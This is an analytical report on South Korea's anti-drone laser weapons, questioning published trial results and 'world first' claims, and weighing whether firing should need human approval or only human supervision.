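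The best evidence of the laser's performance comes from the 2023 trials. Yang reported that ADD fired 30 times at drones flying 3 kilometres away and hit all of them. This was a large advance on a 2020 demonstration, in which the target was an iron plate 1 kilometre away. Officials gave the distance and the number of shots, but the published accounts omit the weather and the drones' speed and type. If the targets were slow multicopters in clear air, the results would be weak evidence that the laser could hit a fixed-wing drone in haze.

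*Hanwha Systems' laser weapon intercepts all target drones in live demonstration* (Nam, 2026) lists the six targets in September 2026 as four "drones" and two "UAVs". If Hanwha was using the words as DAPA does, the drones were rotary-wing and the UAVs were fixed-wing. Wu describes one target as small and approaching at high speed, but doesn't give the speed.

The result is somewhat more impressive given the setting, a defence ministry exhibition where 6 of 17 demonstrations of drones and counter-drone systems were unsuccessful (Jeon, 2026, *Six of 17 Drone Demonstrations Unsuccessful*). Some of the drones that crashed had worked in rehearsal, according to Park Su-chan.

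The military prepared four targets for the Armed Forces Day ceremony on 1 October, but one crashed on take-off and another left the safety zone, so its operators cut the power. The military blamed the weather and said it had achieved its aim, according to *Another Drone Crashes before President Lee's Eyes* (Kwon, 2026).

The laser hit the other two drones. Park Su-yu (2026), in *Cheongwang Shoots Down Only Two of Four Targets*, called this half a success. That is harsh on the laser, because the two lost drones never reached the area where it could fire. The day's results reflect poorly on the target drones, and they don't show how well the laser works in bad weather.

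Two weeks later, about 500 people at an army exercise watched lasers shoot down three drones out of three. Nam's opening line credits Cheongwang with all three, but a 30-kilowatt vehicle-mounted laser also took part (Scanlon, 2026, *South Korean lasers down three drones in Army demo, Hanwha says*). Hanwha did not say in either account how many drones each laser shot down. If Block-I hit only one, we can learn almost nothing about its reliability from the result.

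Hanwha announced the September and mid-October results while it was trying to sell lasers abroad. That doesn't suggest the results are false, but companies choose which successes to publicise. South Korea itself launched all the targets in these tests, and its crews knew they were coming.

### Was it the world's first?

Hanwha's claim that Cheongwang is the world's first operationally deployed laser weapon is wrong if taken literally. In 2014 the US Navy put a 30-kilowatt laser on the USS Ponce in the Persian Gulf and authorised the captain to use it in self-defence. The US Army began sending 20-kilowatt anti-drone lasers overseas in 2022.

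Israel's Iron Beam, which has an output of up to 100 kilowatts, was still in development when Block-I entered service in December 2024. But Israel later disclosed that its troops had already used less powerful prototypes to shoot down Hezbollah drones that year. Army Recognition also lists Russia's Peresvet laser as operational since 2018, though it seems to be meant for blinding satellites.

Armada International judged that South Korea appeared to be the first country to move ahead with a production system, whereas the American and Israeli weapons had been prototypes or small batches. The United States was still trying to catch up on numbers in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the military needed hundreds of directed-energy weapons, according to Gertz in *Military moving to rapidly to build, deploy advanced laser weapons*. However, a South Korean official told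 Kim in 2024 that the United States and Israel were ahead in the technology.

### Block-II and the export vehicle

Block-II is meant to make the laser mobile. In 2020 ADD planned to have a 30-kilowatt weapon on a truck by 2030, according to Janes. DAPA has requested 10 billion won for the project in 2027 and expects to spend 160.8 billion by 2031, Wu reports. If Block-I already produces 27 kilowatts with its new oscillator, a 30-kilowatt Block-II would add little power, and its main benefit would be moving with the troops.

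On 1 October 2026, the military showed a Block-II prototype mounted on an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, along with a towed laser of about 100 kilowatts for use against missiles, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It did not say when either weapon would enter service, according to SecurityLab's *Killer on Wheels* (2026).

Hanwha may have a mobile laser ready for foreign customers sooner. It has built a prototype 50-kilowatt laser on its Tigon armoured vehicle and told Adamowski that it plans to start serial production by the end of 2027. The company says it is discussing exports of Cheongwang with potential buyers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

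## How much of the defence should be automated?

South Korea would gain most from automating the detection and identification of drones and the sharing of their tracks, because these steps failed or ran late in 2022. Automatic firing is harder to justify in peacetime, when almost everything on the radar is harmless. It makes more sense in a war, when dozens of attack drones could arrive together and a fast laser might be idle most of the time while someone approves each shot.

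A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves the shot, while one with a human on the loop may fire unless a person stops it. Both arrangements allow everything before the shot to be automated. Even with a human in the loop, software could find a drone, classify it and aim a laser at its engine, then wait for someone to press a button.

A person on the loop needs time to stop a laser from firing on the wrong target. They have a real chance if the laser takes 15 seconds to bring down a drone, but barely any if it takes 2. Faster lasers therefore weaken this kind of control, even though they make it more tempting.

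### What the makers describe as automatic

In Block-I, the fine tracking that keeps the beam on its spot must be automatic, since nobody could do it by hand.

It is less clear who authorises the shot. Nam and Ryu (2026), in *All Three Drones Caught by Laser*, both report the number of hits and the cost of firing in the October 2026 army exercise, but not who approved the shots or whether the laser can fire without approval. Ryu adds that Block-I hit its six targets in succession in September, but doesn't give the intervals between hits, which would help show how long aiming and approval take.

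The critical-area system has a control console, so someone evidently operates it. It is unclear whether that person has to start the jammer or can only stop it.

Hyundai Rotem, which makes the K2 tank, describes a more automated defence. In June 2026 it presented an anti-drone turret for armoured vehicles at Eurosatory, an arms fair in Paris. According to Herald Business' *K2 tank, HR-SHERPA also on display at Paris show* (2026), the turret's software works out a drone's type, distance and altitude, ranks the threat and carries out the first response, jamming. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Rotem to Participate in Eurosatory 2026* (2026) lists the later responses as ramming the target with drones, firing from the turret and using an active protection system.

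Hyundai Rotem refers to "automated response functions", according to UPI's *Hyundai Rotem unveils AI-powered anti-drone technologies at defense fair* (2026). None of the three reports specifies whether a person must approve the turret's fire. The term "unmanned turret" means only that nobody sits inside it. The company showed a scale model and a video, so it was describing a design rather than tested performance.

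Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a vehicle, are a useful precedent for automated defence. A rocket fired from 200 metres away can arrive in about a second, so the system has to fire automatically. Armies accept this partly because the system protects only a small area for a very short time. Automating the defence of the sky over a city would require much broader permission.

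Hanwha's H-SHORAD is a vehicle with a radar, a 30-millimetre gun, interceptors and jammers. According to the trade publication GBP, it can neutralise swarms "autonomously", which could mean without human approval or only without help from other units.

### How long approval takes

A simple calculation shows why automatic firing is attractive. Suppose a group of drones flies straight at a laser with a range of 3 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, they cross that distance in 108 seconds. The number that the laser can stop is:

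drones stopped = 108 ÷ (dwell time + time to re-aim + time to approve), rounded down

This example assumes that re-aiming takes 3 seconds and approval, where needed, takes 10. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Block-I. With a 15-second dwell time, the laser stops six drones if no approval is needed and three if a person approves each shot. With a 2-second dwell time, it stops 21 without approval and seven with it. Approval takes up about a third of each engagement with the slow laser and two thirds with the fast one, so it becomes the main delay as lasers improve.

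But this assumes that the laser sits idle while the person thinks. Other arrangements do better:

| When a person approves | Stopped with 15-second dwell | Stopped with 2-second dwell |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 21 |
| Before each shot, with the laser waiting | 3 | 7 |
| During the previous shot | 5 | 10 |
| Once for the whole group, as it comes into range | 5 | 19 |
| Separately for each drone, before it comes into range | 6 | 21 |

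The last row depends on early detection. The Seoul garrison's small-drone radar had a range of 9 kilometres in 2022. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 216 seconds to get from that distance to the edge of the laser's range, enough time for one person to approve firing on 21 drones at 10 seconds each. Under these assumptions, good detection and identification remove the delay even if a person must approve each shot.

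Early approval has its own problems. The radar would have to hold a steady track, which the garrison's did not. A drone that was over the river when someone approved the shot could be over an apartment block when the laser fires. And a person who approves shots at 21 drones in three and a half minutes may stop checking any of them properly, which would make human approval a formality.

The calculation also overstates the laser's performance. It assumes that every shot succeeds, even though a beam takes longer to burn a distant drone, and that the weapon never pauses to cool. Heat is a constraint in practice, and Ryu reports that Hanwha's 30-kilowatt vehicle laser uses a material that absorbs heat as it changes state. If the drones flew at 200 kilometres an hour, they would be in range for only 54 seconds, and the fast laser would stop ten if it could fire without approval but three if it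 needed approval.

### Birds and balloons

At about 1 p.m. on 27 December 2022, the day after the incursion, the military detected an unknown object near Ganghwa. It tracked the object for three hours and sent up fighters and army aircraft, much as it had the day before. The JCS then concluded that it was a flock of birds, as Jang reported in *North Drone Sparks Military Response as 'Bird Flock' Takes Flight*. Ganghwa County had already texted residents that a drone was in the area. The military said it had fired no warning shots.

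Fighters took off again early the next morning after another faint track appeared on radar, and the noise startled people in Incheon, Goyang and parts of Seoul. Yang writes in *Military Dispatches Fighter Jets at Bird Flock* that a pilot who found the object thought it looked like a balloon.

People made the original mistakes here, although false alarms like these are usually an argument for keeping people involved, and the pilot's visual check did work. On 26 December, operators in Seoul failed to recognise a real drone. Over the next two days the military scrambled jets after birds and a balloon, and Yang suggested that public criticism was the reason. The operators were watching the same radars but had become much more nervous. Software would apply the same standard on all three days, and the military could test it beforehand on recordings of birds.

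Better identification would also help the guards. For *Counter-Drone System Evaluation Framework induced by RMA Thinking Process*, Cho, Son and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 counter-drone officials from the industry ministry and power companies, and visited six important facilities. They concluded that a detection system that cannot tell birds, kites and sky lanterns from drones creates needless work and makes guards less alert. The officials also wanted cameras to turn immediately towards whatever the radar or radio scanner finds, because otherwise the chance to stop a drone may pass.

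Automatic firing is different because real incursions are rare. The JCS said in January 2025 that North Korea had sent drones about ten times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *JCS: "We Sent Drones to North Korea in 2022"*. If these all came after the first drones were found in 2014, that is about one a year. Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 harmless objects a day and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a hostile drone. That would cause one false alarm a day, or about 365 for every real incursion. A soldier with a camera could easily check one alarm a day, but a fully automatic weapon would shoot at the harmless object.

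How sure the military should be before firing depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a hostile drone, *M* the harm from letting a hostile drone through and *F* the harm from shooting at something harmless. Firing is the better choice when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a missed drone, the military should be at least 91% sure that a target is a hostile drone before firing. If a missed drone is ten times as bad as a wrong shot, 9% is enough. A surveillance drone like those of 2022 is closer to the first case, and a drone carrying explosives towards a barracks is closer to the second. The same weapon might therefore need a person to approve each shot in peacetime ("in the loop"), but only to supervise and step in if necessary during a war ("on the loop"). The decision to switch between these modes would then be at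 least as important as any single shot.

### Firing over a city and at a border

Falling wreckage and stray laser light are dangers over Seoul that call for caution about automatic firing. They also partly support automation, because before each shot a computer could check the line of fire against aircraft positions and a map of buildings much faster than a person could.

It is therefore safest to automate the decision not to fire. If the computer wrongly blocks a shot, a drone escapes, which in peacetime is usually less harmful than firing by mistake. Automatic jamming also carries risks, because jamming satellite navigation near Gimpo or Incheon could affect civilian aircraft.

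A shot fired at the border can have political consequences. The Demilitarized Zone extends 2 kilometres on each side of the Military Demarcation Line, so a laser at the zone's southern edge with a range of 3 kilometres could hit a drone 1 kilometre north of the line. The 2022 manual called for warning broadcasts and warning shots there, but a laser beam makes a poor warning because it is invisible and silent.

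Daum's *N. Korean drones cross border* (2022) reports the columnist Choi Hyun-ho's view that North Korea wanted to test the South's readiness and could use return fire to justify further provocations. South Korea need not let the drones pass because of this risk, and the United Nations Command found that the armistice permitted it to shoot at them. But an officer, unlike software with a fixed rule, can weigh the risk of escalation on a particular day.

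An automatic defence could also shoot down South Korea's own drones. South Korea sent drones into the North twice in 2022, according to the JCS statement in The Asia Business Daily. A drone returning from such a flight is a small, slow object crossing the border from the north, which is what an automatic defence would be designed to detect. The operators would need to know about the flight, but in 2022 the headquarters did not even share the track of an enemy drone.

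### Does it matter that nobody is on board?

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is about machines killing people. A drone has no crew, so this objection doesn't seem to apply to shooting one down automatically, provided the target really is a drone and nobody is underneath it.

The reply fails if the software mistakes a paraglider or a light aircraft for a drone, if the wreckage lands on someone, or if the shot leads to an exchange of fire. It is also weaker for a gun than for a jammer, because a gun turret built to shoot at drones can also shoot at people, and only its software and its crew's orders would prevent this.

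People can also die if waiting for approval lets an armed drone through. This is a reason to allow automatic firing over open sea or empty ground during a war, but a much weaker reason to allow it over Seoul in peacetime.

### Yang Uk's missing links

Yang Uk, a researcher at the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, makes the strongest case for urgency. In May 2026 he wrote that frontline units had acquired some detectors, jammers and short-range interceptors, but lacked the network and doctrine to properly link detection, identification, decision and interception.

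North Korea is pursuing drones that use AI. Kim Jong Un said in August 2024 that the country would introduce the technology, and state media reported in March 2025 that he had inspected attack drones equipped with it. Yang Uk says it is unclear whether North Korea has built advanced autonomous weapons, but he thinks it is clearly moving toward them. A drone that flies low and chooses its own route and target leaves defenders less time to react. Yang expects that in a war the North would send thousands of small attack drones against the front and hundreds of long-range ones against air bases and command posts.

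Drones that guide themselves would also have no control link to jam, so the defence would rely more on lasers, guns and interceptor drones. Approval time matters most for these weapons.

Even so, his argument mainly supports better data sharing. He calls for AI in detection and in systems that support commanders' decisions, which is different from letting a machine decide to fire. The events of 2022 also support better data sharing. The Seoul garrison found the drone 31 minutes after 1st Corps first saw it. Nobody had sent Seoul the track during that time, so an automatic weapon there would have had no target. A 10-second approval would have added less than 1% to the delay.

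The case for automatic firing improves once the links work. If hundreds of drones arrive together and every headquarters sees them at once, human approval could be the slowest step. South Korea could train more operators, but its population is shrinking, and Yang Uk sees drones and robots as almost the only way to make up for the shortage of soldiers. The military could prepare by building an on-the-loop mode for wartime and testing it over an empty range, while keeping a person in the loop in Seoul.

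### Rules and promises

South Korean researchers and officials have faced the question of autonomous weapons before. In February 2018 KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, opened a defence AI laboratory with Hanwha Systems. That April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST because they feared it would help develop autonomous weapons. Its president, Shin Sung-chul, replied that the university would not develop weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. His promise covered KAIST's research but not Hanwha's own products.

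In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 countries endorsed the summit's *Blueprint for Action*, which says that people remain responsible for the use of military AI and calls for appropriate human involvement, including in the use of force. The document is not legally binding, and "appropriate" could mean either a human in the loop or a human on the loop.

South Korea has taken a similar position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it joined the United States, Japan, Britain and three other countries in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law and regulate the rest. The articles are general and do not address Block-I, but an anti-drone laser with a human on the loop could probably satisfy them if its operators limited its targets and where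 and when it could fire.

Domestic law is less of a constraint. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. Its human oversight requirements for high-impact AI would therefore not apply to software used only in a military weapon. Other laws and the military's rules of engagement would determine whether a person must approve each engagement (human in the loop) or only supervise and be able to intervene (human on the loop). A counter-drone system that a civilian airport also uses might not qualify for the exemption.
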